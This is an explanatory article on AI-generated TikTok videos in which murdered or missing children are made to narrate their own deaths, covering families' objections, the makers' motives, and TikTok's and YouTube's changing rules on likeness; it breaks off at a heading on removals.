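# AI-generated true-crime videos of child victims on TikTok and TikTok's response

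## What are the AI videos in which murdered children describe their own deaths?

The videos are short clips, most of them on TikTok, in which an AI-generated child claims to be the victim of a real crime and tells the viewer how it happened. The child looks into the camera and speaks in the first person, in a synthetic voice, usually over sad or ominous music. The makers do not know the families or ask their permission. Most of the children they portray died by murder or abuse; a few are missing. The BBC reported in *AI videos for TikTok of dead children shock families* (2023) that makers began posting the clips in large numbers in about April 2023. The trend became widely known at the end of May, when Rolling Stone wrote about it. Other outlets followed within days, and most accounts of the earliest videos come from the Rolling Stone article.

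The clips belong to true crime, the genre of podcasts, television series and books that retell actual crimes as entertainment. The magazine Document Journal cites a YouGov poll suggesting that nearly half of Americans watch or listen to it. Reporters usually call the clips deepfakes, meaning AI-made video, images or audio that realistically show a person doing or saying something they did not. They appear in the For You feed, TikTok's main stream of recommended videos, so viewers can come across one without searching for it or following an account that posts them.

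People had used AI to make the dead speak before 2023, and some families have chosen to do it. Document Journal gives the example of a 2022 deepfake music video in which a murdered rapper describes the night of his death. His mother led the making of the video as part of a campaign against knife crime, whereas no relative had agreed to the TikTok clips.

### How the videos are made

Making one of these videos takes little skill, and the maker's main choice is where to get the face. The BBC explained that software available online lets anyone create a simple human figure, animate it and have it read a script in a computer-generated voice.

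Some makers animate a photograph of the real child, often one that ran in the news, so that the lips move. Taylor (2023), in *'Disgusting': Vile TikToks show animated James Bulger*, described a clip in which the mouth of James Bulger, a British two-year-old killed by two older boys in 1993, moves as he gives his name. Others use software to invent a child who may look nothing like the victim, though the story still comes from a real case. The difference matters because TikTok's 2023 rule depended on whether a video contained the likeness of a real young person, and an invented face arguably is not one.

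Only the photo-based type of video clearly fits the definition of a deepfake, but the press uses the word for both types. Published view counts combine the two, so it is unclear which drew the larger audience. The same victim could appear in both types. The Journal's *Mother of murdered two-year-old James Bulger condemns “sick” AI-generated clips* (2023), relaying Daily Mirror reporting, mentions cartoon-like clips with an avatar beside railway tracks and one that looked like an actual photo of the boy.

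The scripts are similar. Many open with a name or the worst fact of the case, because a TikTok video has only seconds to stop someone from scrolling past. The child then recounts the events in order, including the death. Townhall (2023) quotes one video whose speaker died at five months. The voice doesn't always suit the child. The Journal reported that British victims often spoke with American accents, and the games site Kotaku said the narrator of one popular clip sounded robotic.

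The speaker ends by asking viewers to do something, such as follow the account, post a theory about an unsolved case, or say in the comments whether the killer should go to prison. TikTok's recommendation system responds to this kind of activity, so the request helps the clip reach more people.

### The "Rody Marie Floyd" video

The example that outlets retold most often came from the account @truestorynow. OODA Loop's *AI Deepfakes of True-Crime Victims Are a Waking Nightmare* reprints Rolling Stone's description of it. A baby with large blue eyes and a floral headband gives her name as Rody Marie Floyd and says she lived in Mississippi with her mother and grandmother. She says that one day, when she was hungry and would not stop crying, her grandmother put her in the oven. She ends by asking viewers to follow her so that more people will know her "true story". A melancholy pop song plays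 in the background.

There was a real case, in 2018, and Rolling Stone compared the two.

| | In the video | In the real case |
|---|---|---|
| First name | Rody | Royalty |
| Age | 21 months | 20 months |
| Race | White | Black |
| Manner of death | Burning | Stabbing; the body was also burned |

The video kept the surname, the state, the grandmother and the oven from the real case. Rolling Stone also reported that prosecutors had charged the grandmother with murder earlier in 2023. The video presents that accusation as eyewitness testimony from the victim.

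Makers and reporters have given different reasons for the changes to victims' faces and names. Another account, Nostalgia Narratives, said it avoided real photographs out of respect for the family, according to All That's Interesting, a popular history site. Al-Sibai, in *True Crime Ghouls Are Using AI to Resurrect Murdered Children*, thought makers changed these details to get around TikTok's new rule on deepfakes of young people. Kotaku repeated that suspicion but said some of the wrong details might be honest mistakes.

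Little besides the makers' own word supports respect as the motive, and evasion of TikTok's rule is only a plausible guess. Respect is hard to reconcile with this video. An invented face spares the family from seeing their child's photograph talk, but anyone who knew the child would recognise the story immediately, and a curious stranger could find the case in a minute with the surname and the state. Evasion explains the new face and perhaps the new first name, but not an age that is wrong by one month, which looks like carelessness. Many makers also can't have worried much about the rule, because they went on animating real photographs after TikTok announced it in March 2023.

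### Audience and money

@truestorynow had nearly 50,000 followers when Rolling Stone described it, according to the OODA Loop reprint. Kotaku's writer searched briefly that same week and found many similar videos with more than 100,000 views, and one with more than two million. Most of the popular ones had a child as the speaker. Kotaku also found accounts that featured adults, including President Kennedy, and All That's Interesting mentions George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in 2020.

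The BBC came closest to a systematic count, finding 170 different TikTok videos of James Bulger alone over two months. Two of them, both in Vietnamese, had about four million views combined. Reporters found these videos by searching, and they are more likely to notice those with many views. The figures show that single clips drew millions of views, but the size of the whole audience is unknown.

Paul Bleakley, who teaches criminal justice at the University of New Haven, told Rolling Stone that he thought the makers wanted a strong emotional reaction because nothing wins attention online more reliably. Nearly every later article repeats this explanation. He found the videos uncomfortable to watch and suspected that this "might be the point", as Al-Sibai reports. In The Mary Sue's *Deepfakes of Murder Victims Are Everything That’s Wrong With AI*, Siobhan Ball argues that the clips do not need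 to look real, since nobody is supposed to believe that a dead person is talking. In her view, they work through shock and a false sense of closeness to the speaker, which keeps people watching to the end. That would explain why crude animation did so little to reduce view counts. Neither Bleakley nor Ball had data on viewers, though, so both accounts are interpretations of the format.

Watching to the end matters because TikTok's Creativity Program Beta, which shared money with creators, required videos to run for at least a minute. Richards, writing for the American watchdog Media Matters in *TikTok is failing to contain violent beheading content on its platform*, looked in early 2024 at an account with nearly a million followers that specialised in animated victims and prisoners. One of its videos, in which a murdered man describes his own killing, ran for one minute and three seconds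 and had five million views. Richards found no videos on the account shorter than 60 seconds.

She also could not establish that TikTok had paid for that video, and no report has traced a payment to any of these clips. The account did openly advertise a course on earning money online, asking visitors to its profile whether they wanted to make "10k per Month" and linking to a page selling it. The BBC found that a student in London was similarly using his YouTube channel to promote AI "storytelling" videos as a fast way to gain followers on TikTok. He said he had gained 47,000 in under three weeks.

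People could profit from the videos in at least two ways, by making money from views and by teaching others how to get them. The teaching may help explain why accounts in different countries produced such similar videos, although nobody has shown that their owners took the same courses.

### From Poland to everywhere

One of the earliest clips to make news was a Polish video about an adult. In April 2023 a TikTok account posted a one-minute video of a woman who had disappeared in 2010, aged 19, on her way home from a nightclub in Sopot. "Today I will tell you my story," she says. PetaPixel's *Deepfake Video of Missing Woman ‘Returning’ is Condemned* (2023) reported that it had more than 3.4 million views. The account had a French name, *histoire sanglante* ("bloody story"), but its tags on the video were in Polish, including the Polish for "for you". The video's backing track, a piece of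 stock horror music for piano and music box, is the one Richards heard ten months later in the American video with five million views.

Videos of children followed almost at once. That same April, a Canadian woman received a TikTok in which an AI version of her 11-year-old daughter talked about her own murder, the BBC reported. In June, clips appeared in which a girl missing in Florence seemed to appeal for help. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake of Missing Child Causes Distress and Misinformation in Florence* (2023), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that the clips misled some viewers. Software writes the database's summaries, so this one deserves some caution. When a child is missing rather than dead, a false appeal for help can send people looking in the wrong place.

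Videos about British cases followed in July. Besides James Bulger, they showed Madeleine McCann, who disappeared in Portugal in 2007 at the age of three, and Peter Connelly, the toddler whom the British press called Baby P. The Journal reported that at least one maker appeared to be in the Philippines and that there were versions in Spanish and French. The BBC also found some children's stories retold in German, Italian, Polish and Portuguese. By August the Washington Post was describing a trade in videos about the world's best-known crimes against children. OODA Loop's *AI is being used to give dead, missing kids a voice* (2023) reproduces the opening of that article. Famous cases were useful to the makers because they come with photographs, a ready-made plot and an audience that already knows the name, and the same script can be reused in any language.

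The videos soon covered recent killings as well as old and famous cases. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Social media accounts using AI videos of dead children* described clips of American children whose pictures the makers had taken from news coverage. The report is undated but probably comes from about late February 2024, because it links to a story about the Supreme Court's hearings on social media moderation, which took place then. The video with five million views that Richards examined went up three days after the killing it described and got the weapon wrong.

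Some videos in this format also feature the perpetrators. *Fact check* (Thoms, 2024), a June article for the German broadcaster DW, covered AI-generated criminals who "confess" on TikTok, often to millions of viewers. Townhall had noticed perpetrators speaking alongside victims on the account @mycriminalstory a year earlier.

Other video makers invented the crimes. 404 Media's *A ‘True Crime’ Documentary Series Has Millions of Views* describes how the Denver Post received a flurry of tips in August 2024 about a YouTube video on a murder in Littleton, Colorado. Almost two million people had watched it, but a reporter at the paper found that the murder had never happened. The man behind the video said he had exaggerated the details so that people would realise it was fake, according to Xataka On, a technology site, but dozens believed him anyway. Luck's *AI adds cruel twist to 'true crime'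 genre*, a report for the British radio station LBC, describes a TikTok video about a Nebraska serial killer of the 1940s who never existed. It had more than 19 million views, several times the figure for any single victim video mentioned above. An invented crime has no grieving family to complain about it, and evidently it can still draw a large audience.

The genre still included real children, however. Luck also found a fabricated emergency call, viewed over 700,000 times, in the voice of a 20-month-old who had died of neglect and was too young to have made such a call. In July 2025, the BBC's *James Bulger's mum seeks AI law to curb clips of murder victims* described accounts that still used the 2023 format in every post, with avatars of victims from around the world. The BBC found similar videos on YouTube and Instagram.

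In May 2025 TikTok added AI Alive, a feature that animates still photographs, as Android Authority's *I used TikTok's new AI tool to make my photos come alive* (2025) described, though nothing connects it to the victim videos. In January 2026 Indicator found more than 20 AI videos on TikTok and three other platforms that impersonated a woman whom an immigration officer had killed in Minneapolis. The videos were made to mock her. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Won't Say If It Violates Its Policies to Upload AI-Generated Videos*, reported on Facebook videos built entirely around begging, in which sobbing AI-generated children plead for likes and follows so that the police will not arrest them.

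## What do victims' families object to, and how do the makers answer?

The fullest account of a parent's objections comes from Denise Fergus, James Bulger's mother, who spoke to the Daily Mirror in late July 2023 and to the BBC two years later. Her objection is narrower than the headlines, which mostly quote the words "sick" and "disgusting". LBC's *James Bulger's mother condemns 'disgusting' AI clips on TikTok of murdered son* (2023) quotes the Mirror interview at length. She said "I have not got a problem with that" about telling the story, since everyone knew it anyway, but she could not accept someone using "the face and a moving mouth" of a dead child. The clip that reportedly upset her most looked like a photograph of James speaking.

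Kym Darby, who chaired the James Bulger Memorial Trust, made the same distinction to Sky News (2023). She said Fergus did not mind people talking about James, because it raised awareness, "especially for the younger generation", but the clips had overstepped the line. The family's objections went beyond AI videos, though. Sky News also linked to an earlier story about their outrage over a short film about James.

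Fergus's husband, Stuart, heard about the clips from friends and relatives and asked one of the makers to take them down. According to the BBC's *James Bulger's mother criticises 'sick' AI clips of murdered son*, the man replied that he did "not intend to offend anyone" and wanted to make sure such crimes never happened again. Taylor quotes the end of the message, which asked Stuart Fergus to "continue to support and share my page". The maker may not have realised who was writing to him, or he may have pasted a standard reply.

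In July 2025 Fergus told the BBC that the clips were "something that you can't get away from". She described going on social media and finding the person she had lost "there, talking to us". By then she wanted a new law. Her view of the makers may have softened a little. In 2023 she said they must be disturbed, but in 2025 she said they "don't understand how much they're hurting people".

### Other families

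Few other relatives have objected under their own names. The only clear example in English-language coverage from 2024 to 2026 is Jacqueline Gallacher, whose daughter was an adult, aged 25, when a man pushed her off a pier in Scotland. STV News' *Mum 'disgusted' by AI TikTok of daughter telling story of her killing* reported in 2025 that after somebody sent Gallacher the video, she commented under it that this was her daughter and that the account was "talking a whole load of rubbish". The maker blocked her. The account had more than 11,000 followers and had animated dozens of women who had died in violent crimes. Victim Support Scotland, a charity, said it had already helped another family, which it did not name, get a video removed from the same account.

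The small number of public complaints does not show that most families are indifferent, because a relative who complains has to discuss the killing with reporters and risks sending more people to the clip. Other families may never have seen the video about their child, particularly if the maker changed the name or posted it in another language. Still, most of what is known about families' views comes from one mother who has dealt with the press for decades, and other parents may feel differently.

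Campaigners have spoken on behalf of some families who have not spoken themselves. Lawanda Hawkins, who founded the American group Justice for Murdered Children, told FOX 11 Los Angeles, "This is a baby, and we're allowing this". Relatives have also found chatbots imitating their dead children on Character.ai, a site where users make bots that play a person. OECD's *AI Chatbot Mimics Murdered Teen, Family Outraged* (2024) records one family's anger at a bot that used their murdered daughter's name and picture without asking. Nolan's *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide* (2025) reported that the mother had found AI versions of her son on the site.

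### The case for the videos

The makers have said little in public beyond the message to Stuart Fergus and a few statements about raising awareness. Their viewers have said more in defense of the videos. Townhall found many commenters who said the videos gave victims a voice they had never had, and some who said people would otherwise forget these crimes.

This argument has some merit. The death of a baby from abuse may get a day or two of local news, and far more people learn that the child existed from a clip with two million views. Darby's remark shows that the Bulger family also wants young people to know what happened, and TikTok is an obvious place to reach them. The commenters seem moved by the children's suffering.

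The awareness argument works best for victims nobody has heard of. It has little force for James Bulger, whose story, his mother said, everyone in Britain already knows. Preventing further crimes is a much bigger claim than raising awareness, because viewers would have to learn something that helped them stop the next one. They don't learn that from the closing appeals for follows and comments.

A larger problem is that the makers don't need an avatar to raise awareness. A narrator could give the same facts in the third person, over the same photograph, and Fergus has said she does not object to people telling the story. The makers could reply that fewer people would watch, which may well be true, since most of the popular clips Kotaku found had a child as the speaker. But they would then have to argue that the extra viewers are worth the family's distress, and no maker is on record making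 that argument.

### Does an invented face answer the objections?

How much it helps to invent a face, as some makers do, depends on which objection a family is making.

Using a different face helps most with distress. Fergus spoke of the horror of seeing her son's "little face moving", and a stranger's face would not have had that effect. The change would not have helped Gallacher as much, because she also said that her family did not need to be reminded of the death at all. It also would not remove the gore. Bleakley, the criminal justice lecturer, asked people to imagine a parent finding an avatar based on their child "going into very gory detail", as All That's Interesting relates.

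Avoiding true crime does not protect relatives from the videos either. Friends and family told Stuart Fergus about the clips, and Gallacher and the Canadian mother whose case the BBC reported in 2023 were each sent one. A friend who recognises the case could just as easily pass on a clip that shows an invented child. Nobody has measured how much the videos harm relatives, so the evidence is what a few of them have said. The maker's answer, that he meant no offence, does not address how the videos affect them.

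Lack of consent is a much stronger objection to the use of a victim's photograph than to the video as a whole. Journalists and podcasters do not need a family's permission to describe a murder, and a rule requiring it would end most crime reporting. Fergus does not ask for such a rule. But relatives often release a picture so that the public can help find a child or see who has died, and a maker who animates it uses it for a purpose they never agreed to. Inventing the face removes that objection. Relatives can still object to the use of the name and the story, but the makers can fairly answer that true crime has always used both.

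The complaint about profit is separate from the objection to using the child's face. Debbie Adams of Victim Support Scotland told STV News that the makers were adding to families' trauma "for clicks and presumably for monetisation". The payments remain unproven. Newspapers, publishers and streaming services make money from murder, so profit alone doesn't set the videos apart, but it is a reason to doubt makers who say they only want to raise awareness.

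False details are a problem whether or not a video uses a real photograph, and an invented face arguably adds another false detail. The Mississippi video, for instance, changed the child's race. Gallacher's complaint was partly about accuracy, and Kym Morris, who chaired the Bulger trust in 2025, told the BBC that "truth" needed protecting, along with dignity and families' wellbeing. Fergus would presumably object even to a video that got the facts right, because her published complaints concern the face and the voice.

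One of the Bulger clips shows why accuracy does not make a video acceptable. In it the boy says he could have been alive "if my mom turned right", but she turned left. According to the Washington Post, as reproduced by OODA Loop, Fergus had once said that turning left was among her biggest regrets, because if she had turned right she would have seen the two boys leading James away. A narrator could have reported the regret as hers, but the maker had her dead son say it, which makes it sound close to an accusation.

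Julie Carpenter, who studies ethics and emerging technology, told Mantzarlis (2026), in *'Digital desecrations'*, that AI impersonation moves from depicting the dead to "ventriloquizing them", and that the performance "borrows the authority of the person's likeness". She was talking about videos that mock people who died tragically, which use real faces. A clip with an invented face has less of that authority, but it can still borrow some from the child's name and the real case. Her objection therefore applies better than Fergus's to videos with invented faces. It is also the best reply to commenters who say that the videos give victims a voice. Gallacher said, "My daughter is not here to tell her story," and every word in the videos comes from the maker.

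### Avatars that families made themselves

Document Journal compared the TikTok clips with the music video that a murdered rapper's mother helped make, and concluded that "the difference, of course, is consent." If consent were the only difference, people should have few complaints about an avatar that the parents wanted.

Manuel and Patricia Oliver made an AI avatar of their son Joaquin, who was 17 when a gunman killed him and 16 others at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. They had campaigned for gun control since his death. The former CNN correspondent Jim Acosta interviewed the avatar on his online show on 4 August 2025, which would have been Joaquin's 25th birthday. *The voices of kids murdered in the Parkland mass shooting* (Spencer, 2024) describes an earlier project that used AI versions of victims' voices in automated calls to lawmakers who supported the National Rifle Association,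 the gun lobby.

The conversation lasted about five minutes and covered basketball, Star Wars and gun violence, according to Semafor. The parents had built the avatar from things their son had written, said and posted online. Acosta asked it what had happened to their son, the question that every TikTok clip answers. It replied only that gun violence at school had taken him too soon, with none of the detail that fills the TikTok scripts, and went on to talk about safety.

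Critics still called the interview a "grotesque puppet show", according to TheWrap's *Jim Acosta's Interview With AI Parkland Shooting Victim Torched*. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2025) was gentler with the parents and conceded that Joaquin might have agreed with every word. But it insisted that "the dead cannot consent" and that his age made this worse. The writer was most disturbed when Acosta told the father that the public was now hearing "from one of the kids".

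Manuel Oliver answered critics of the interview in a video that Mediaite's *Dad Hits Back At Critics Slamming Jim Acosta Talk With AI Model* transcribed. He said that the interview had been the parents' idea and that anyone troubled by the AI had "the wrong problem", since the real problem was that someone had shot his son. He was less consistent about what the avatar was. In that video he said that AI meant "we can bring him back", but ISPR's *Presence after death* (2025) quotes him as saying he did not want anyone to think he was trying to bring his son back. He said his wife would spend hours asking the avatar questions and loved to hear it say "I love you, Mommy". NPR's *AI 'deadbots' are persuasive* (2025) quotes him calling it "just another advocacy tool".

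Joaquin's parents approved of this avatar and it evidently comforts them, so the objections about distress and stolen photographs don't apply. But their approval doesn't make the avatar's opinions on gun laws Joaquin's own. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, told STV News that even relatives who love us "can misunderstand us", and she expects people to start leaving instructions about such uses in their wills. That might work for adults, but not for two-year-olds.

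Asking the family for permission also doesn't help when family members killed the child, as they often did in the cases these accounts choose. Townhall described a video about a baby killed by her mother, father and uncle, and their permission would not have made the video any better.

A family's consent does not protect outsiders either. After a man shot Christopher Pelkey dead in a road-rage incident in Arizona, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, made an AI video of her brother and played it at the killer's sentencing. She wrote the script, in which Pelkey forgives his killer. The judge said he loved the video and imposed the maximum sentence, ten and a half years. In 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals ordered a new sentencing, and CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reported that the court had found the video unreliable. Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated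 Video Swayed the Judge*, quotes the court's comparison with an earlier murder case, in which a judge had seen photographs of a dead police officer's children at his grave. The court considered those photographs close to unfair but at least real, whereas the AI video "does not reflect actual events".

The court and Fergus both object to showing a dead person speaking lines that someone else wrote, though the court was protecting a defendant and Fergus is protecting the memory of her son. Wales told Gault that if the ruling stands, she is prepared to read the script aloud herself at the new hearing, which she says would be lawful.

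## Do TikTok's rules forbid these videos?

Denise Fergus objects mainly to the use of her son's face, and TikTok's rules are clearest about faces. Since April 2023 they have forbidden animating a photograph of a real child without permission. It is much less certain that they forbid videos in which an invented child tells the same story. TikTok has rewritten the relevant page three times since the videos appeared, and the version strictest about children applied for only sixteen months, from May 2024 to September 2025.

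### From "digital forgeries" to likeness

Before 2023, TikTok had one short rule on manipulated media. Its *Community Guidelines* (2022) prohibited "digital forgeries" as a kind of harmful misinformation. To break this rule, a video had to both "mislead users by distorting the truth of events" and cause significant harm to someone. A video that kept to the facts of a case arguably did not mislead users, and so did not break the rule, even if it distressed the victim's family.

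Another line in the same guidelines came closer to describing the victim videos. It prohibited content that "re-victimized or capitalizes on minor victims of abuse" through reshares or "reenactments of assault or confessions". But TikTok listed that line under the sexual exploitation of minors, so it probably didn't apply to other crimes.

TikTok announced a new rule on 21 March 2023 and brought it into force on 21 April. Pretoria News' *TikTok bans some deepfakes amid moderation changes* (2023) reported the announcement the same day. TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023), which contains the rule, defined synthetic media as content created or modified by AI. The rule banned synthetic media with "the likeness (visual or audio) of a real person" if that person was under 18 or an adult private figure. It gave makers more freedom with public figures, whom TikTok defined as adults with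 a significant public role, such as politicians and celebrities.

Everyone else is a private figure. Nobody under 18 can be a public figure, so a child doesn't lose protection by becoming famous, even in cases as well known as those of James Bulger and Madeleine McCann.

Under this rule, makers no longer had to deceive anyone or cause significant harm to be in breach. It made no exception for permission, even from adults. TikTok probably did not write the rule with the victim videos in mind, because it announced the rule shortly before makers began posting them in large numbers.

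### Why a label is not enough

The 2023 page also required people to disclose any synthetic media that showed realistic scenes, using a sticker or caption such as "fake" or "not real". TikTok then added a switch that lets creators label a video as AI-generated when they post it. The Partnership on AI case study *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content* describes how the company had difficulty deciding how much AI editing should require disclosure.

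A label protects viewers from mistaking AI for real footage, while the likeness ban protects the person shown in the video. TikTok justified the ban in 2024 on privacy grounds. Viewers who see an "AI-generated" label on a clip of James Bulger know that he never spoke those words, but his mother still has to see him appear to say them.

While the 2023 policy was current, TikTok told creators on a help page about its AI labels that AI content showing private figures was not allowed "even if disclosed". A creator who labels an animated photograph of a private figure has therefore followed the labeling rule but still broken the ban on such content.

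### The 2024 version: adults can give permission

TikTok released the next version of its rules on 17 April 2024, and it took effect on 17 May. *Integrity and Authenticity* (2024) replaced "synthetic media" with "AI-generated content" (AIGC) as the main term. It also defined likeness as "a clear representation of an individual", which might include the person's face, body, voice or distinctive mannerisms.

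Under the new version, TikTok would act against AI content showing an adult private figure only if it learned that the person had not given permission. There was no such exception for anyone under 18, so neither they nor their parents could authorise an AI version of them. TikTok's public summary, *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content*, makes the same distinction between adults and minors.

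TikTok's list of banned content goes further. Its entry for children reads "Realistic-appearing people under the age of 18". The entry doesn't use the word "likeness" or require that the child be real, so taken literally it also covers invented children.

### The 2025 and 2026 versions

TikTok removed the separate ban on using young people's likeness in the next version of its rules. It released that version on 14 August 2025 and applied it from 13 September, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026), a log of changes to the rules. TikTok attached the full text to a report it filed with California's attorney general. The list now bans "using the likeness of private figures without consent", and everyone under 18 still counts as a private figure. The rules therefore still protect a real child's likeness, but only if nobody has consented to its use. TikTok does not explain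 who can consent for a child.

TikTok may not have meant to relax its rules. In an overview page archived by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, TikTok said it wanted its guidelines to be "easy to understand", and one rule for adults and children is simpler than two. The change also makes little difference to the makers of victim videos, who did not ask anyone's permission, and matters more to parents who want to make an avatar of their own child.

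The 2025 list also bans "sexualized, fetishized, or victimizing depictions". TikTok does not define "victimizing". If the word covers presenting someone as the victim of a violent crime, the ban might apply to these videos whatever face the maker used, and it is the closest TikTok has come to naming them. But "sexualized" and "fetishized" are about sex, and a moderator could reasonably read "victimizing" the same way.

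TikTok published the current version of its Community Guidelines on 25 August 2026, and it took effect on 24 September, according to ConductAtlas' *TikTok Community Guidelines*. The changes ConductAtlas found on the overview page concern regulated goods. TikTok kept its summary of the AI rules word for word. The summary, which ConductAtlas' *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement* reproduces, includes a ban on AI content that "harms individuals".

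The detailed list may have changed even though the summary did not. Rodrigue (2026) writes in *TikTok AI disclosure policy*, a guide for marketers based on the new version, that some content is off-limits "label or not", including AI content that could harm a real person. This is consistent with the 2025 rules but too general to show how the new version treats videos about invented children. The 2025 list is still the latest detailed wording available for judging particular videos.

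### Three test cases

The table applies the likeness rules, and the 2024 ban on realistic children, to three kinds of video.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animated photograph of James Bulger | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden without consent |
| An invented face telling a real child's story under a changed name | Probably allowed | Forbidden on a literal reading, if the child looks real | Probably allowed |
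| An invented crime | Allowed | Allowed, unless the speaker looks like a real child | Allowed |

The Bulger clip clearly broke the rules, because the photograph shows a real, recognisable child. Even if James counted as an adult because he would have been in his thirties by 2023, he would be a private figure, and the maker would still need permission under the later versions. A cartoon of him is slightly less clear, because the 2024 list includes only realistic-looking children. But TikTok's general ban that year covered any likeness of a young person, and its definition of AI-generated content included cartoons, so a recognisable cartoon of James should still have broken the rules.

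The second case is much harder because the Mississippi video gave the victim a new face, first name and race, so it contained no obvious visual or audio likeness of a real person under the 2023 rule. A surname and a life story can identify someone without being a likeness. TikTok also required creators to label realistic scenes, which it defined as including "fake people". This suggests that it had not banned all invented people.

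Some evidence points the other way. The help page applied the ban to the likeness of a "real or fictional person" who was a private figure. Taken literally, that would forbid almost every AI-generated human who was not a celebrity. But on the same page, TikTok gave videos of fictional people as an example of content to label. The ban was probably loosely worded, although a moderator could have relied on the phrase to remove a video of an invented child.

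The case for removal was stronger in 2024. The entry about children omits the word "likeness", but the entry about adults directly below it uses the word, which suggests that TikTok left it out of the children's entry on purpose. However, the introduction to the same section and TikTok's public summary both describe the children's rule as a ban on "the likeness of young people". An invented child is not clearly a representation of any individual.

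Even read literally, the rule covers only images of children that look real. TikTok's test was whether an image would lead someone to believe the person shown was real, as a photograph might. Many of the avatars were crude, so creators who used worse software could be less likely to break the rule.

The argument that TikTok's rules literally ban all realistic AI children became much weaker in 2025. The ban now depends on the likeness of a private figure, and TikTok added a separate ban on accounts that focus on AI images of young people in adult clothing or sexualised poses. It would hardly have needed the separate ban if it still prohibited all realistic AI children. If a video doesn't use a private figure's likeness, the maker can probably keep it up with a label, unless the rule on "victimizing depictions" covers it.

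A video about an invented crime has no real victim whose likeness it could use, so if the speaker is an adult, none of the three versions of the rules forbids it on likeness grounds. The 2024 list may have covered a video showing a realistic child, but that depended on how the child looked, not on whether the murder had happened.

### Labelling, misinformation and graphic content

The labelling duty applies to all three cases if the video looks realistic, but it is a weak ground for removal because a maker can comply by adding a label. Under the 2025 rules, TikTok can also add the label itself, or remove or restrict the video, depending on the harm it could cause. Cartoons in an artistic style and ordinary computer-generated voices that do not imitate a known person don't need a label, so some of the crudest clips may not have needed one.

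The misinformation rules look more promising because so many of the clips contain errors, but in 2023 they excluded "simply inaccurate information" and required significant harm, which could include severe psychological trauma. A mother could claim such trauma, but she would have to link it to the false details, and Fergus's complaint is about the use of her son's face.

TikTok's rules fit a false appeal from a missing child, as in the Florence clips, better than an invented murder from the 1940s. Searchers might act on the appeal, and TikTok excluded unverified information about an emergency from the For You feed. An old murder creates no such urgency. It also fell outside the ban on misleading AI content, which in 2024 covered fake authoritative sources, fake crisis events and false depictions of public figures.

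The fabricated emergency call that LBC found comes closer to breaking the rules, since a listener could take it for an official recording. But it may not contain the child's likeness, because a child that young had no speaking voice to copy.

TikTok's 2022 rules on graphic content mostly covered what a video shows, such as violent deaths, injuries and burned remains. The victim videos usually show a child talking, and the violence is in the script. By 2025 the overview page had a broader ban on "extremely graphic, violent, or disturbing content", especially if it could distress viewers. A moderator could apply that ban to a detailed account of a baby's death, whether the baby was real or invented, but would have to decide how disturbing words alone can be.

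The closing appeals for follows might also make a video ineligible for the For You feed. The 2025 guidelines exclude "misleading claims meant to boost views or popularity" from the feed, and a fictional baby who asks for follows so that more people will know her "true story" arguably makes such a claim. The video would stay on TikTok but lose the recommendations that bring in most strangers. A family could argue more directly from the ban on likeness than from any of these rules.

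### What TikTok leaves unsaid about the dead

None of these versions states whether a dead person's likeness has the same protection as a living person's. The best evidence that it did at first is that in 2023 TikTok made an exception for "a historical figure featured in a history lesson", which would have been unnecessary if the ban applied only to the living.

That exception did not seem to cover children, because TikTok listed it as an example of permitted videos of public figures, and its rules don't count anyone under 18 as a public figure. A teacher could apparently show an AI Winston Churchill but not an AI Anne Frank, who died at 15. A video maker might describe the Bulger case as history, but James could not qualify as a public figure either.

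The 2024 version explicitly allowed "the likeness of a deceased individual in certain educational settings" and gave the example of a First World War veteran in a museum exhibit. This exception was wider than the old one, since an ordinary veteran is not usually a public figure. TikTok did not say whether the exception overrode the ban on showing children.

Makers who claim to raise awareness could have tried to use the exception for "certain educational settings." A 60-second clip that ends by asking for followers is very different from a museum exhibit, but the wording lets TikTok decide what qualifies. The avatar of Joaquin Oliver would have been a harder case. He was 17 when he died, so his parents' approval could not have made the avatar acceptable under the 2024 rules, but an educational purpose might have.

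In 2025 TikTok dropped the exception, and the AI section no longer mentions the dead. The only permitted uses it lists are humour and art. Since a ban on using someone's likeness "without consent" makes no obvious sense for a person who can no longer consent, TikTok could read it in at least three ways:

- The rule protects only living people, which would leave the Bulger family without it.
- Nobody can consent for the dead, so every realistic AI version of a dead private figure is forbidden, including those that families make.
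- The next of kin can consent, which seems the most natural reading but gives TikTok no answer when parents disagree or when one of them killed the child.

The table above assumes that the first reading is wrong, because it would be strange for a rule about private people to stop covering a child once he is murdered. TikTok could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

### YouTube's more specific rule

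In its log of policy changes, YouTube announced that from 16 January 2024 it would penalise content that "realistically simulates deceased minors" describing their death or the violence they experienced. The rule also covered victims of "deadly or well-documented major violent events". Gizmodo's article *YouTube* presented the announcement as a ban on AI videos of dead children in true crime.

YouTube later widened the rule. By August 2026, its *Harassment & cyberbullying policies* prohibited content that "realistically simulates deceased or abused individuals describing their death or violence experienced". The new wording covers survivors of abuse and adults whose deaths were not part of a major event. It doesn't mention AI, so it applies regardless of which software produced the video.

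YouTube's rule clearly covers the animated photograph of James Bulger. It also handles the invented face better than TikTok's rules do, because it applies to what the video simulates, and a clip can simulate a dead child without copying the child's features. A maker who has also changed the name could still argue that the speaker is fictional. The invented crime probably falls outside the rule, since no one died. Like TikTok's 2024 list, the rule may not cover the crudest avatars because of the word "realistically".

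YouTube normally gives a warning for a first violation and may close a channel that gets three strikes in 90 days. It can also close a channel with fewer strikes if the channel is "dedicated to a policy violation", a description that would fit accounts that post only victim avatars.

YouTube makes exceptions for content whose main purpose is educational, documentary, scientific or artistic. It adds that these exceptions are not permission to harass someone, but a true-crime maker could plausibly claim that a video is educational or documentary. The family's consent is not a listed exception, so the music video that the murdered rapper's mother led would have to qualify as art or education to stay on YouTube.

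## Has TikTok removed the videos, and can the law make it do so?

TikTok has removed some of the videos each time a major outlet has written about them. Denise Fergus and her husband both said they had asked the company to act and heard nothing back. No British or American law clearly requires TikTok to take the videos down.

### Removals from 2023 to 2025

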